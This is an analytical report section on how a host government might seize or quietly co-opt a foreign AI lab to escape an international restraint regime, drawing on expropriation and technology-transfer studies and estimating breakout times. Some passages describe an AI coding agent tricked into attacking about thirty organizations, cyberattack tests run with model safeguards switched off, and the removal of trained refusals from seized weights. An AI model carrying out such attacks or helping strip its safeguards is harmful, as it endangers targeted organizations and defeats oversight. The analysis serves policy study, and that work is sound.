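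The cases are also weak evidence of why people cooperated. Nexperia's Chinese employees were paid locally, had a Chinese parent company and had received a notice with instructions on whom to obey. British Steel's workers were trying to save their jobs. Both groups kept working, but it is unclear how they would have behaved if one of those conditions had been different.

Most of these governments were trying to keep something running or stop it from leaving, and none was trying to escape a restraint regime. Most of the businesses made steel, beer or simple chips, which are far easier to check than research. Wingtech and the Dutch officials are still in dispute, and a settlement could change which side appears to have gained from the split.

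## Statistical studies of expropriation, seized patents and lost scientists

Famous disputes are a skewed sample of what governments do, so this section looks at studies that gather cases by a fixed rule. Researchers have counted expropriations across the developing world, traced what American firms did with seized German patents, and measured how German universities fared after the Nazis dismissed many of their scientists. These studies measure how often governments take foreign firms and how useful seized knowledge is without the people who produced it, though none of them is about AI or a government escaping a treaty.

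### How often governments take foreign firms

Stephen Kobrin, an American professor of management, built the best-known count of takings in developing countries. He counted "acts", each being the forced divestment of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. A government that took twenty oil companies in 1972 would add one act to the count, the same as a government that took a single sugar mill.

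The count for 1960 to 1985 is 598 acts of expropriation in 79 countries. More than 300 governments held power in those countries during that period, and 28 of them carried out 374 of the acts, or about 13 each. The others averaged fewer than one. A foreign company's risk therefore depended heavily on which government was in power.

The largest wave of expropriation came in the 1960s and 1970s, when governments in Latin America and in newly independent African and Asian countries took over the local businesses of multinational companies. Kobrin expected takings to keep declining after that, and Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, found that they did. ("LDC" stands for less developed country.) Many of these countries had begun to protect foreign investors and sell off state companies, so Minor thought expropriation unlikely to return in the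 near future. Takings rose again from the mid-1990s, though up to 2006 they stayed rarer than in the 1970s. Foreign mining and oil companies were the most exposed.

Counting acts of expropriation hides the size of each taking, and GAO's *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*, a report by the US government's auditors, found it virtually impossible to get complete figures for the value of what American companies had lost. The count also leaves out secret orders, recruited employees and rich host countries such as Britain. A low average rate would also be little reassurance to Google or Microsoft if a restraint regime had just given the host a strong new reason to act.

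### Why governments took mines more often than high-technology plants

The economist Raymond Vernon explained many of these takings with what he called the *obsolescing bargain*. Before a company digs a mine, the host government needs its money and expertise, and nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable. The company can go elsewhere, so it gets good terms. Once it has built the shaft and the railway, it can't move them. The risk has gone, local engineers have learned to run the mine, and the ore will sell on the world market whoever owns it. The government can now demand higher taxes, then a share of the company, and perhaps eventually all of it.

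Vernon noted that this process could reverse, with companies regaining their early advantages when an industry's technology became more demanding or its efficient scale of production grew. Oil companies, for example, recovered some bargaining power when production moved into deep water, where host governments needed their skills again.

Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He found that bargaining power explained how companies and host governments divided control, but that manufacturing lacked the inherent shift of power towards the host that others had found in oil and copper. Power could shift to the host where technology was mature and the plant was not closely tied to a global network. Where technology kept changing and production was becoming more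 international, the shift was very slow, and the company might even gain power.

A government that seized a plant of the second kind would get its existing process but lose access to later versions. It might also find that the former owner was the only customer for the plant's parts.

Kobrin's study is about bargaining in general, with seizure as its extreme case. He measured bargaining success mainly by the American parent's share of each subsidiary, which can mislead. A 60 percent stake is a poor result for a company that wanted full ownership when the government wanted it to hold 50 percent, but a good one for a company that wanted 66 percent when the government wanted it to hold 40. Brazil and Mexico supplied a third of the observations, though adjusting for this changed the results little.

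An AI lab has more in common with Kobrin's fast-changing industries than with a mine. Most of a parent company's sunk investment in the host country is office space, and its researchers there depend on a steady supply of chips, models and code from headquarters. A host that seized the office would lose that supply.

A restraint regime could remove this protection. If the home state stopped Google from developing better models, headquarters would have nothing new to send to London, and the technology already there would become mature in Kobrin's sense. The host would then lose much less by seizing it.

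### What American firms gained from German patents

*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) provides the best estimate of what a country gains from seized technical knowledge. It studies the German chemical patents that the United States confiscated in the First World War and licensed cheaply through the Chemical Foundation. American firms took licenses on 727 of them. Moser and Voena sorted 128,953 American patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields of chemistry, 336 of which contained at least one licensed German patent.

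They then compared how much patenting by American inventors grew in those 336 fields with how much it grew in all the others. High tariffs on German chemicals and better scientific training should have helped every field, so any extra growth in the 336 probably came from the licenses. Each of these fields gained an extra 0.151 American patents a year, an increase of nearly 25 percent over the average of 0.619. Moser and Voena summarize the increase as about 20 percent.

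The foundation granted most of the licenses between 1919 and 1922, but the gain was strongest in patents issued after 1931. Inventors had applied for those two or three years earlier, so Moser and Voena put the lag at eight to nine years. They think American firms spent most of that time learning how to make the German products.

In one anecdote from their study, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from the confiscated patents during a 1923 court case and failed. DuPont had more than patents to work from, because a British firm that had bought a seized German factory agreed to share its secrets, but DuPont still struggled for several years to make synthetic indigo.

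The main weakness of the study is that American firms chose which patents to license. The estimate is too high if they chose fields where demand was already strong, and too low if they chose fields where they were furthest behind. Among other tests, Moser and Voena looked at French inventors, who could not get the licenses, and found no similar gain in the same fields. When they used all the patents that firms could have licensed, not just the ones they did, the estimate was slightly smaller with one method and somewhat larger with another. The finding that the licenses helped therefore looks solid, though the size of the effect is less certain.

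A separate analysis of DuPont found that its own licenses raised its patenting about four times as much as did licenses held by other firms in the same kinds of field. This fits the idea that firms learned mostly by working with a process themselves, but DuPont may have licensed patents in areas where it already planned to do research.

A 20 percent gain after eight years would be close to useless to a state seeking breakout. But eight years is how long American firms took to start inventing more, and they could copy existing products sooner.

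### The effect on German inventors

*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) used German patents and the same episode to test whether seizure discourages the people whose work a government takes. Invention in Germany rose 28 percent in the fields where American firms had taken licenses. Baten and colleagues believe the true effect may be larger, because wartime demands had already left those fields in a worse position than others.

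A brief on the study, written for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that the licenses were nonexclusive, so a German firm could suddenly face several American rivals using its own invention. That may have pushed German firms to invent more to stay ahead.

German companies also resumed patenting in the United States in the 1920s, soon after losing thousands of patents there. But the United States was a huge market and Germany had just lost a war, so this may not show that foreign companies would return as quickly to a host that seized an AI lab. Moser and Voena suggest that the lack of lasting harm may depend on the seizure being a one-time response to an emergency.

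The German response is a poor guide to what would happen under a restraint regime. An AI company whose lab was seized by a host state might want to respond by building something better, but its home state would have forbidden that. The home state would then have to choose between keeping the limit and letting its companies race.

### Machines with and without training

The firms Moser and Voena studied had documents but not the original experts. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, ask how far a country gets with machines but without the experts. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build the "156 Projects", a large group of factories modeled on Soviet ones. It supplied modern machinery and sent experts to train Chinese engineers, supervisors and technicians. The experts were supposed to stay for about three years on average.

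The program ran late, and the two governments fell out in 1960. When Soviet aid stopped, some steel plants had received machines and training, some had received only machines, and others had received neither. Before the aid, the plants had been similar and developing at the same pace. Giorcelli and Li could therefore compare them over the next 40 years almost as if the aid had been assigned at random.

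For about six years, plants that received only Soviet machines did better than plants that received neither machines nor training. Their lead then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant. Plants that had also received training were about 20 percent ahead of the machines-only plants after 20 years and roughly 50 percent ahead after 40. Only the trained plants developed new steelmaking processes and bought modern equipment to replace the old machines as they became obsolete.

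Over 40 years, the training mattered far more than the machines. But a government attempting breakout has a much shorter horizon, and the plants that received only machines did gain an advantage in the early years. If seized chips and model weights worked the same way, a host could have a useful lead before its lack of know-how held it back. AI methods change faster than steelmaking, so that lead would probably last less than six years.

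The Soviet experts were also teaching on their government's orders, and China had invited them, so the study estimates the value of willing teachers only.

### Scientists, buildings and equipment

In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Waldinger (2016) used both events in *Bombs, brains, and science* to compare the loss of people with the loss of physical facilities. Some science departments lost many scientists while others lost none, and bomb damage also varied widely between departments.

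When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its research output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ from one another) and stayed lower in the long run. Output fell by only 0.05 standard deviations after a 10 percent loss of facilities, and it later recovered. Losing star scientists was especially damaging.

A host may well need to worry about equipment as well as staff, though this seems to suggest otherwise. Chemists and physicists in the 1930s needed little equipment by modern standards, and many could carry on in another building. A bombed department also usually kept most of its facilities, while a lab that headquarters had cut off might lose nearly all its computing power in an afternoon. Multiplying Waldinger's figure by ten to estimate the effect of such a loss would be unsafe, because researchers who lose only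 some of their equipment can share the rest.

The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes research that points the other way. Scientists who lost specialized equipment in explosions, fires and floods at research institutions produced substantially less afterwards, and the reduction persisted. The two results are compatible if ordinary rooms and benches are easy to replace and specialized equipment is not. For an AI researcher, the specialized equipment would include the company's internal software as well as its chips.

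Many of the scientists whom Germany dismissed went to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, compared patenting by American inventors in the émigré chemists' fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists, and found that it rose 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. They also ran a test using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, since émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, and again found a substantial increase.

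Moser and colleagues found that the gain came from new researchers whom the émigrés drew into their fields, rather than from higher productivity among American inventors already working in those fields. A host that openly hired away a lab's staff might see a similar effect, as local students and engineers joined the new arrivals. A secret program would get much less of this benefit, because it could not advertise its experts or let them teach freely.

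The émigrés managed this despite trouble getting visas and antisemitism in American universities, both described in the authors' brief for the Cato Institute. But they had lost their posts at home and had strong reasons to succeed in their new careers. Their record is therefore good evidence about willing recruits but little evidence about a researcher whose passport the host has taken away.

### Why a new owner does not own the staff's skill

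Hart and Moore (1994), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, offer a theoretical reason why people can be hard to take over. In their model, an entrepreneur who needs money from an investor can promise to repay it, but cannot make a binding promise never to leave the project and take the skill it depends on.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a business will earn $10 million if its founder runs it, and that its equipment would sell for $4 million if the founder left. Once the investor has paid for the equipment, the founder can threaten to quit unless the investor accepts less than the agreed repayment. Refusing and taking the equipment would bring the investor only $4 million, so the investor might accept an offer of $5 million. An investor who foresees this threat will lend the founder less.

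A state that has just seized an AI lab is like an investor who has taken the equipment. It owns everything that can change owners, such as computers, files and the lease. The rest of the lab's value depends on whether the researchers choose to use their skill, which the state cannot transfer by decree. If they know how much the state needs them, they can ask for high pay or a say in what they build.

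Unlike Hart and Moore's investor, the state can stop people from leaving the country or punish them for refusing to work. But researchers can withhold their skill while still coming to work, as some of the deported Germans did on Gorodomlya. The state could also replace some of a large lab's hundreds of researchers, whereas Hart and Moore's entrepreneur is one indispensable person. A single engineer would have little bargaining power unless colleagues acted together or the engineer knew something nobody else did.

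The model also includes how long a project's assets keep their value. Model weights normally lose value quickly because rivals soon train something better, so a state that had the weights but not the staff would hold a depreciating asset. If a restraint regime stopped everyone else from training better models, seized weights would keep their value longer, and the researchers' threat to stop work would be weaker.

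The studies cover several combinations of people, equipment and documents, and each has a rough equivalent at a seized AI lab.

| What the country or department gained or lost | Result | Rough equivalent at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Gained patents, without the inventors (Moser and Voena) | About 20 percent more domestic patents, with a lag of eight to nine years | The host has technical documents but no staff |
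| Gained machines, without training (Giorcelli and Li) | A lead that faded within 20 years | The host has chips and weights but no staff |
| Gained machines and training (Giorcelli and Li) | A lead that kept growing for 40 years | The host has chips, weights and willing staff |
| Gained willing scientists (Moser and colleagues) | 31 percent more domestic patents in their fields | The host hires the staff away |
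| Lost buildings, kept most scientists (Waldinger) | A small, temporary fall in output | The staff move to a new office |
| Lost specialized equipment (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition) | A substantial, lasting fall in output | Headquarters cuts the staff off |

None of these studies measured the work of scientists under compulsion, so the table has no row for it. The histories of Eindhoven and Gorodomlya are still the best evidence on that subject.

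### Agreement and conflict with the case histories

In both the studies and the histories, acquiring a technology from documents was slow. The US Army's nitrogen laboratory took more than five years to master a German process even with patents and samples, close to the lag that Moser and Voena found across chemistry as a whole. China, like the Soviet Union with its German rocket engineers, stopped trusting its foreign experts as soon as it had replacements. Giorcelli and Li describe how, after 1949, China employed Japanese engineers who had stayed in Manchuria and had them train young Chinese staff. When Soviet experts arrived, officials replaced the Japanese engineers and banned them from the new machines for fear of spying. Most had gone home by 1953.

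The evidence on speed seems to conflict. The lag in the chemical patents was more than twice as long as the Soviet Union took to launch its own copy of the V-2. But Soviet engineers were copying a finished missile, while Moser and Voena were counting new inventions. The Soviet engineers also had far more German help than American dye makers did.

Kobrin's findings fit poorly with recent events. They imply that a company with fast-changing technology and an international production network should be fairly safe from its host government. Nexperia had such a network, but the network gave leverage to China as well as to the company's headquarters, and both the Dutch and Chinese governments intervened. Manus worked in one of the world's fastest-changing industries, and China still forced Meta to give it up.

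Motive probably explains the difference. Vernon and Kobrin describe governments that wanted a larger share of the profits or more control over their own economies, which gave them good reason not to ruin the business. The Dutch and Chinese governments cared about security and were willing to accept heavy economic damage. A government that thought advanced AI would decide its place in the world might accept even more, so Kobrin's results probably make technology companies look safer than they would be in a breakout.

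Equipment also mattered more in the histories than in Waldinger's study. The German rocket designers who had only drawing boards achieved little, and Nexperia's Chinese units struggled without wafers from Europe. In its dependence on equipment, AI research looks closer to these cases than to a chemistry department in 1935.

### Why prewar science may mislead about AI

The patent study may understate what a host would gain from an AI lab's files. German patents were public, so any American chemist could read them before the war, and the seizure mainly gave firms legal permission to use them. An AI company's code and weights are secret, so taking them would give the host new information. The host could also put the weights to use sooner. A dye maker with a German patent still had to build a factory and get the process to work, but a government with the weights and enough suitable chips could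 run the model almost at once, and could then use it to help understand the seized code.

Waldinger's comparison is more likely to err in the other direction, by overstating how valuable a lab's staff would be on their own. A good chemist in the 1930s could start again in a modest laboratory in another country, but researchers who train frontier models would need thousands of specialized chips to resume their work, and most governments could not provide them quickly.

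AI also changes much faster than chemistry did. Eight and a half years before December 2026, OpenAI had just published its first GPT model, which could do very little that anyone would now pay for. In an ordinary AI race, a host that took as long as the American chemical industry did to learn from what it had seized would be mastering a technology that everyone else had abandoned. If a restraint regime held, the host would have much more time, because the other countries would have agreed not to advance the technology.

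## What a host state would hold after seizing an AI lab

Any account of what happens immediately after a seizure rests on reasoning and scenarios rather than observation. Recent evidence can be used to check parts of it, including the American order that cut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and new figures on how much of the leading labs' own work still needs people.

If the British government seized Google DeepMind's London office and declared that the lab now worked for the state, how much of the lab it controlled at first would depend on where Google keeps each part.

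| Part of the lab | What the host has by the evening | What headquarters can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on machines in the building | A copy it can run, given enough chips | Nothing |
| Code and research notes in the building | Readable copies, some of which rely on systems elsewhere | Stop sending updates |
| Weights, code and data on servers abroad | Whatever staff downloaded before their logins stopped working | Revoke the logins within minutes |
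| Compute | Any chips on the host's own territory | Switch off remote capacity |
| Staff | The people who came to work that day | Tell them to stop, and offer them jobs abroad |
| Money | A very large payroll | Stop paying it |

### Weights and code in the building

A frontier model takes up little physical space. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If Google kept a model of similar size in London, officials could copy it in an afternoon, and Google could not remove the copy afterwards.

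To run the model, the host state would also need hardware and the software that spreads a model across many chips. One copy needs a few servers full of AI chips, and thousands of copies working at once need a data center. If the seized office has that software and someone willing to start it, the model could be answering questions within days.

Code is less self-contained than weights. A lab's training programs depend on other company systems that store data, schedule jobs and report faults, and many of those would be in California. Google also designs its own AI chips, so code written for them might need a lot of work to run well on Nvidia's. The host could therefore study the code to learn how Google trains its models long before it could use it to train one.

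### The access cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic received the order to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the company disabled both models for everyone within hours because it had no reliable way to separate foreign users from American ones.

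The government thought someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that would let users build cyberweapons. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had turned up only minor, known flaws. The government used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately impose a license requirement on a single company without public notice or comment.

The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In three earlier advisory opinions, it had held that using software remotely is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Both models were shut off even though the legal basis for applying the order to ordinary users was doubtful.

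The legal grounds for restricting the staff of a seized lab are stronger. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export controls, and notes that such a control would mainly affect employees who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents. British researchers in London who work directly on Google's models would be among them. But Google would hardly need an order, because it could revoke its employees' logins as soon as it learned of the seizure.

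The June order barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models along with everyone else, and Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could exclude some of the people needed to fix the flaw. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted those employees and certain trusted partners, though Mayer Brown notes that the exemption covered only Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models to have the remaining restrictions lifted. The department kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

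Outlook Business reported that some early users could still access an older version, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to about 200 organizations. A home state that cut off a seized lab in a hurry might similarly miss an account or an older model, and even an older model would be useful to a host state starting from nothing.

The cut-off worked because customers reached both models over the internet and the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. The same order would not have affected a copy of the weights already on someone else's disk. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch", and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned against building on models that might disappear overnight. A government with this concern would want its own copy before any dispute began, and it would have more reason to prepare if the home state cut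 off access readily.

### Data centers with foreign operators

A host state that held the weights could not do much with them without chips. DeepMind gets its computing power from Google, which moves it between projects. An engineer told Fortune (2026) that the company usually responds to a project in trouble with a big reorganization and a "reallocation of compute". Headquarters could therefore cut off a seized office's computing power with the kind of decision it already makes.

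The host might turn to data centers on its own territory, but foreign companies run many of them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) collects public information on 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, representing $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

| Operator's nationality | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
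|---|---|---|
| American | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 36% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues add these figures to an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. They conclude that Washington could claim legal authority over roughly 76 percent of the total (54 percent, plus 48 percent of the remaining 46). They call this an initial estimate. It uses money invested as a measure of computing capacity and relies on data that end in the third quarter of 2024, and China publishes little about its own data centers. The figures are worldwide, so the share in any one host country could be very different.

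Legal authority over an operator also gives a state less control than possession of the building. If Washington ordered an American cloud company to stop serving a British state project, the company would probably obey, but the chips would still be in Britain, and the British government could send in police and engineers. The host would need people who knew the site and a way to run it without the operator's remote systems, which might take weeks or months. It could not easily replace chips that failed or became outdated, because every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues found chip information used American designs.

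Building new capacity is risky as well. About 12 percent of the projects in the review ran into serious trouble such as delays, cancellations or a lack of customers. The rate was 25 percent in France and 36 percent in Russia. A host state that was rushing to build under export controls would probably do worse than these averages.

### The argument that coercion ruins a lab

Staff are the part of the lab that officials can least count on keeping. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, Hallard (2026), who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that a government that forces a lab to work for it will end up controlling one that has fallen behind. The essay extends the real dispute over the Defense Production Act into a fictional scenario in which the US government puts increasing pressure on Anthropic.

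The government first gets an existing model on terms it sets. Better models are on sale within three months, and within a year the government's model may be worse than what hobbyists run at home. The government then demands the newest model, which refuses some military tasks because of how Anthropic trained it, so the government compels Anthropic to retrain it.

Anthropic delivers the retrained model but takes twice as long as usual. People stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Over a month, three or four senior researchers resign, and their teams have to reorganize. Investors become nervous, the company struggles to pay for the computing power it ordered, and the government lends it money and takes board seats. Security clearances then divide the staff into groups that cannot talk freely, and by the end the best models are made elsewhere.

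Hallard gives several reasons to expect something like this. No known method reliably produces a frontier model, so success depends on judgment and some luck. Many of the leading researchers already have tens of millions of dollars, which makes both threats and bonuses less effective. A team can also be worth much more than its members would be separately. Meta hired top researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI with enormous pay packages but still had not caught up with the leading American labs when Hallard wrote in early 2026.

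The Meta example is as much a reason to doubt co-option as coercion, because Meta's recruits came willingly. A host state that hired away thirty of DeepMind's best researchers might also end up without a working lab.

Parts of the story do not apply to a seized foreign office. The host state would fund the office, so there would be no investors to frighten. More importantly, Hallard's lab falls behind because its competitors keep working, whereas a restraint regime would already have stopped the seized office's competitors. A slowdown would then matter mainly because it would give other governments more time to discover the program and respond.

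Reluctant specialists can still do useful work, as the Germans who helped the Soviet Union copy the V-2 did. Hallard's argument is persuasive for a state that wants to lead an open race, but much less so for one that wants to get past a frozen limit.

### Steering a lab instead of seizing it

China may have better options than seizure. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that Beijing gains more by steering China's own AI companies than by owning them. The state can decide who gets computing power, buy a company's products, set technical standards, require companies to register models, and pair firms with state-owned enterprises. It therefore seldom needs to take over a company, and doing so could drive away the engineers, commercial customers and foreign contacts that make the company useful.

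The article lists conditions under which Beijing might go further:

- an indispensable lab resists the state's guidance;
- a model contributes to a serious security or political incident;
- war or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan;
- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with different priorities;
- the state loses control over computing power, for instance because labs use foreign data centers.

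Even then, The Cairo Review expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions before any formal change of ownership.

Steering would work less well on Microsoft Research Asia than on a Chinese start-up, which needs state contracts and local computing power. Microsoft's lab gets its money and chips from an American parent. Beijing could still encourage the lab to publish, cooperate with universities and train Chinese students. It would benefit from all three, which is a good reason to leave the lab alone in normal times.

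Steering also has a limit in a breakout. A government can nudge a foreign-owned lab towards work its parent permits, but not into training a model that the parent's home state has made illegal, at least not without the parent finding out. To get such a model trained, it would have to give orders, recruit staff behind the company's back or seize the office. A restraint regime therefore removes much of the advantage that steering has now. Two of the listed conditions, a war and a dangerous foreign advance, are also when a government would be most tempted to leave such a regime.

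### A dangerous model may be enough

Hallard and the Cairo Review article both judge a takeover by whether the lab stays at the frontier, but a host planning a cyberattack might settle for much less. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic could detect the attackers because they were using its commercial product, but no company would be monitoring a state that ran the same model on its own machines.

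If the model only has to be dangerous, though, the host state may not need to seize a lab. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, and British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The same tests give some idea of what better weights would add.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Took full control of the target program, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
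| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed the whole network attack, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The comparison is therefore unfair to Kimi K3 as a measure of what ordinary customers can do, but it is a fairly good guide to what a host with seized weights could do. The host would still have to train out any refusals built into the weights. In July 2026, seized weights would have been far more useful for this purpose than a freely downloadable model. Woodward and Rogoyski think the gap is narrowing, which would make seizing a lab for its existing models less valuable.

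Staff might not resist a seizure. DeepMind's British researchers, like the managers of Ford-Werke and Opel, would be working for their own country's government. If they cooperated, much of Hallard's argument would fail, though they would still need chips.

### How much of the work still needs people

If AI systems can do most of a lab's research, the host may not need many of the staff. Hallard raises this problem and admits that it conflicts with the rest of the essay. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers would stop functioning under government pressure, but one where 15 executives oversee mostly automated research looks more like a defense contractor, which governments know how to handle. A government could wait to act until the staff had automated so much of their own work that they had lost their bargaining power.

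By September 2026, AI was making 91.3 percent of code changes inside DeepMind, according to an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). But only 11.9 percent of requests to merge new code were fully autonomous, meaning that people had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. For the other 88.1 percent, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts.

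DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, put more weight on automation in an interview published on November 29, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress. In this process, AI helps to design, train and debug its successors, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is compatible with the 88.1 percent, because AI can speed up a lab a great deal while people still direct nearly all of the work.

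The 88.1 percent is the share of requests that involved people, not the share of staff a host would need. One engineer may guide dozens of AI agents at once, and a trivial fix counts as much as a change to the core of a training program. The figure suggests that in late 2026 a host would need some skilled and cooperative people for most tasks, though perhaps far fewer than the lab employed.

Automation makes staff less important only if the host has the AI that does the work. Engineers who are used to an AI writing nine-tenths of their code would lose it when headquarters revoked their logins. They could switch to a model like Kimi K3, or to whatever weights the host had captured, but a weaker assistant would slow them down. Hallard mentions a small real example, in which xAI staff programmed with Anthropic's Claude until Anthropic cut them off. Automated research therefore makes the weights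 more valuable, and it makes staff without weights less useful than the same staff would have been five years earlier.

Officials would also have difficulty judging the results. The Huxiu article points out that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as with a game or a mathematical proof. New research ideas have no such automatic test, and a system that grades itself on a substitute measure may learn to exploit that measure. Officials who could not tell whether a human researcher was trying would have the same trouble with an automated one.

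### An estimate of breakout time

For a rough calculation, let breakout time be the number of months from the seizure until the host has trained a model better than the regime allows. Then

B = A + R + T

where A is the time to regain access to working code, data and tools, R is the time to replace missing people and compute, and T is the training time. The host can look for people and chips simultaneously, so R is whichever of the two takes longer.

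Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a construction time of about 4 months for the fastest frontier data center built so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives an upper limit of about 4.5 months for a training run at current rates of progress, because a longer run would have gone better if it had started later with cheaper chips, better methods and more money.

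That limit follows from three growth rates. Each year, the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.37, the efficiency of training methods by a factor of 3 and spending on frontier training by a factor of 3.5. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, and the limit is one divided by their sum of about 2.67, which gives 0.375 years, or 4.5 months. A restraint regime would slow all three kinds of growth, so a developer would gain less by waiting and a longer training run would make sense. The same paper assumes a limit of 740 days for a developer evading such a regime.

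All figures in the table are in months, and "assumed" marks a number chosen for illustration.

| | Host with weights, fast | Host with weights, slow | Host with people only, fast | Host with people only, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regain working code, data and tools (A) | 0.25 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 4 (assumed) | 9 (assumed) |
| Replace missing people | 1 (assumed) | 6 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 6 (assumed) |
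| Replace missing compute | 1 (assumed) | 4 (Finke) | 4 (Finke) | 12 (Finke) |
| Longer of the two (R) | 1 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Training (T) | 1 (assumed) | 4.5 (training limit) | 4.5 (training limit) | 9 (assumed) |
| **Breakout time (B)** | **2.25** | **11.5** | **12.5** | **30** |

The host with weights also has their code. It can improve a finished model, which takes less training, so an existing local data center might be enough. The host with only people has to rewrite the software from memory and train a model from the beginning, which takes a much larger data center. Finke's building times come from companies that could buy the chips they wanted. Applying them to a host under export controls further assumes that it could build as quickly, which is generous to the host.

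Changing the assumptions shows which of them matter:

- If the host with only people already had enough chips, as China might, its fast case would fall from 12.5 months to 9.5.
- If its staff could rewrite the software while the data center was going up, the fast case would fall to 8.5 months and the slow case to 21.
- If they worked as slowly as the staff in Hallard's story and took twice as long over the software, the fast case would rise to 16.5 months.
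- If AI halved the time needed to replace people in the slow case with weights, the total would fall only from 11.5 months to 9.5, because the host would still be waiting four months for its data center.
- If the host could not get chips at all, it would never finish.

The weights would be worth much less to some hosts than to others. Finke puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones, so in an open race, American weights would save China roughly that much time. A country with no frontier company would save far more time but would be less able to build on the weights.

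*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same problem formally and finds similar lengths of time. In the model, a country six months behind a leader that has paused catches up in 12 months, or in 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. It advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's methods, which closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month. The model doesn't include seizure and its numbers are also illustrative, so the similar results don't confirm the earlier estimates, but the model supports the view that compute makes a very large difference.

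Gan also calculates how much time other countries need to respond. In the main example, an agreement stops being worth keeping if a country that cheated could reach the frontier in less than about 6.9 months, because deterring it would take more monitoring than either side would pay for. A host with the weights would take much less time than that in the fast case, while a host with only the people would take much longer in both cases. Finke recommends that a country give four months' notice before leaving an agreement. On the fast assumptions, a host that already held the weights might have the forbidden model before the notice expired.

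### Open seizure and quiet co-option

A host state could also recruit a few employees instead of seizing the office. Recruitment would give it different things and carry different risks.

| | Open seizure | Quiet co-option |
|---|---|---|
| Yield at the start | Everything in the building, and hundreds of staff for as long as they stay | What a few insiders can copy or explain |
| Yield later | Falls as headquarters cuts access and people leave | Continues while the company suspects nothing |
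| Risk of detection | Certain, on the first day | Rises with each insider and each month |
| After detection | The host keeps the office and its copies but loses remote systems | The host keeps its copies but loses its sources |

The more insiders a state co-opts and the longer it relies on them, the more likely the company is to discover at least one. If the company has a 2 percent chance each month of discovering any given insider, independently of the others, the chance that it discovers nobody is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of insiders times the number of months. The risk of discovery is then 2 percent with one insider for one month, 52 percent with three insiders for a year, and 91 percent with ten insiders for a year. The 2 percent is invented, and in reality one discovery would probably lead investigators to the others, but the risk would climb steeply for almost any plausible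 figure.

Co-option therefore works well for getting weights, since one successful copy is enough, but poorly for running a research program, which needs dozens of people for many months and chips that inspectors might count. Seizure, by contrast, gives the host a large staff at once, but unless the weights are in the building, it also triggers the cut-off that keeps them out of reach.

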